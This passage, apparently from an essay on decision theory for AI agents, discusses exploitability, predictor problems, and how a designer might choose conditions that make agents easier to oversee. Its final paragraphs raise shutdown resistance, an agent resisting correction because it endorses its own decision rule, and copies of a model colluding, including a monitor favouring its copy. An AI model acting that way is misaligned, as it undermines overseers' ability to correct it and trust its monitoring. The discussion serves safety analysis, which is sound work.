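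The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument that an agent must have *complete* preferences to avoid exploitation. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose that an agent prefers A to A−, which is A minus a dollar, but has no preference between B and either of them. It could swap A for B and then B for A−, and so lose a dollar. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. The agent can still choose freely between A and B, but once it has given up A, it won't accept A−.

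The rule would also help in Gallow's three-box problem. After asking for A, the agent would refuse to pay $60 for B, because it has already turned down B for free. The rule wouldn't help in the Adversarial Offer, where CDT recommends a bad purchase in a single choice and the buyer has turned down nothing better. To follow the rule, an agent must also remember its past options. If one copy of a program turns down A and another copy accepts A− without knowing this, their owner still loses the dollar.

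The philosopher Adam Bales questions how much pressure agents face to remove their inconsistencies. An agent loses money only if it meets someone who makes the right offers in the right order. If exploiters are rare, an agent may do better to tolerate an occasional loss than to spend resources removing every inconsistency. This argument is persuasive for an agent that few people study, but less so for a widely sold model, since anyone with a copy can try thousands of offers on it in private and use the best one on every other copy.

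The cases about predictors are a further difficulty for the argument, because a predictor can take money from both causal and evidential theorists, though both maximise a kind of expected utility. Pressure to avoid exploitation could therefore push an agent away from both theories, and might lead it to choose whole policies instead. How the agent changes depends on the predictors it meets.

### What a designer might want

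To judge decision theories by performance, a developer must first choose a measure. Sjölander's population-wide measure is a natural choice, since a release gives every copy the same theory. He shows that under certain assumptions the best theory on this measure is what he calls personal decision theory, on which each agent maximises utility according to its own model of what it would get from each act. A developer also has to consider how other people may respond to the release. In the careful car example, this means that a test that varies the car's behaviour in secret can give the wrong answer. Against a predictor who reads policies, satisfying dominance and ratifiability can lower an agent's earnings, as it does for the learner that takes both boxes. Non-exploitability matters to a designer whenever someone has a reason to study the agent.

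Other conditions make an agent easier to oversee. If an agent reverses its choice between two options when someone adds a third it would never choose, an overseer can learn little from tests on short menus about its choices from longer ones. If its judgments depend on its forecasts of its own choices, an overseer has to know those forecasts too. A learner whose phases keep getting longer might spend an entire trial in one phase and behave differently after release. Dynamic consistency helps because the agent then carries out the plan it reported at the start.

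An agent that its overseers can predict is also easier for a blackmailer or a rival to predict. Randomising partly solves this problem. In Death in Damascus, an agent that goes to each city half of the time can get the best possible average outcome even if its developer publishes this policy, provided that nobody can foresee the draws. The overseers then know the odds but not what the agent will do next, which may be acceptable when it chooses a route but not when it chooses a medicine.

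A designer might deliberately leave out some conditions. Thornley is interested in incomplete preferences partly because of the problem of shutting agents down. An agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter run has no reason to give anything up to prevent its own shutdown, and his rule is meant to let it lack that preference without becoming easy to exploit. Self-recommendation can also make an agent harder to control. An agent that fully endorses its own decision rule has a reason to resist correction, even if its developer made a mistake in designing it. Keeping to plans is also risky if the plan rests on a bad prior, as it did for the updateless agent that gave No-mega too high a probability.

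Cooperation between copies is harder to judge. Two customers whose assistants negotiate with each other may both gain if the assistants cooperate. But if two shops use copies of the same model to set prices, cooperation can keep both shops' prices high at their customers' expense. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another has even more reason to want the monitor to ignore the fact that the other model is a copy.
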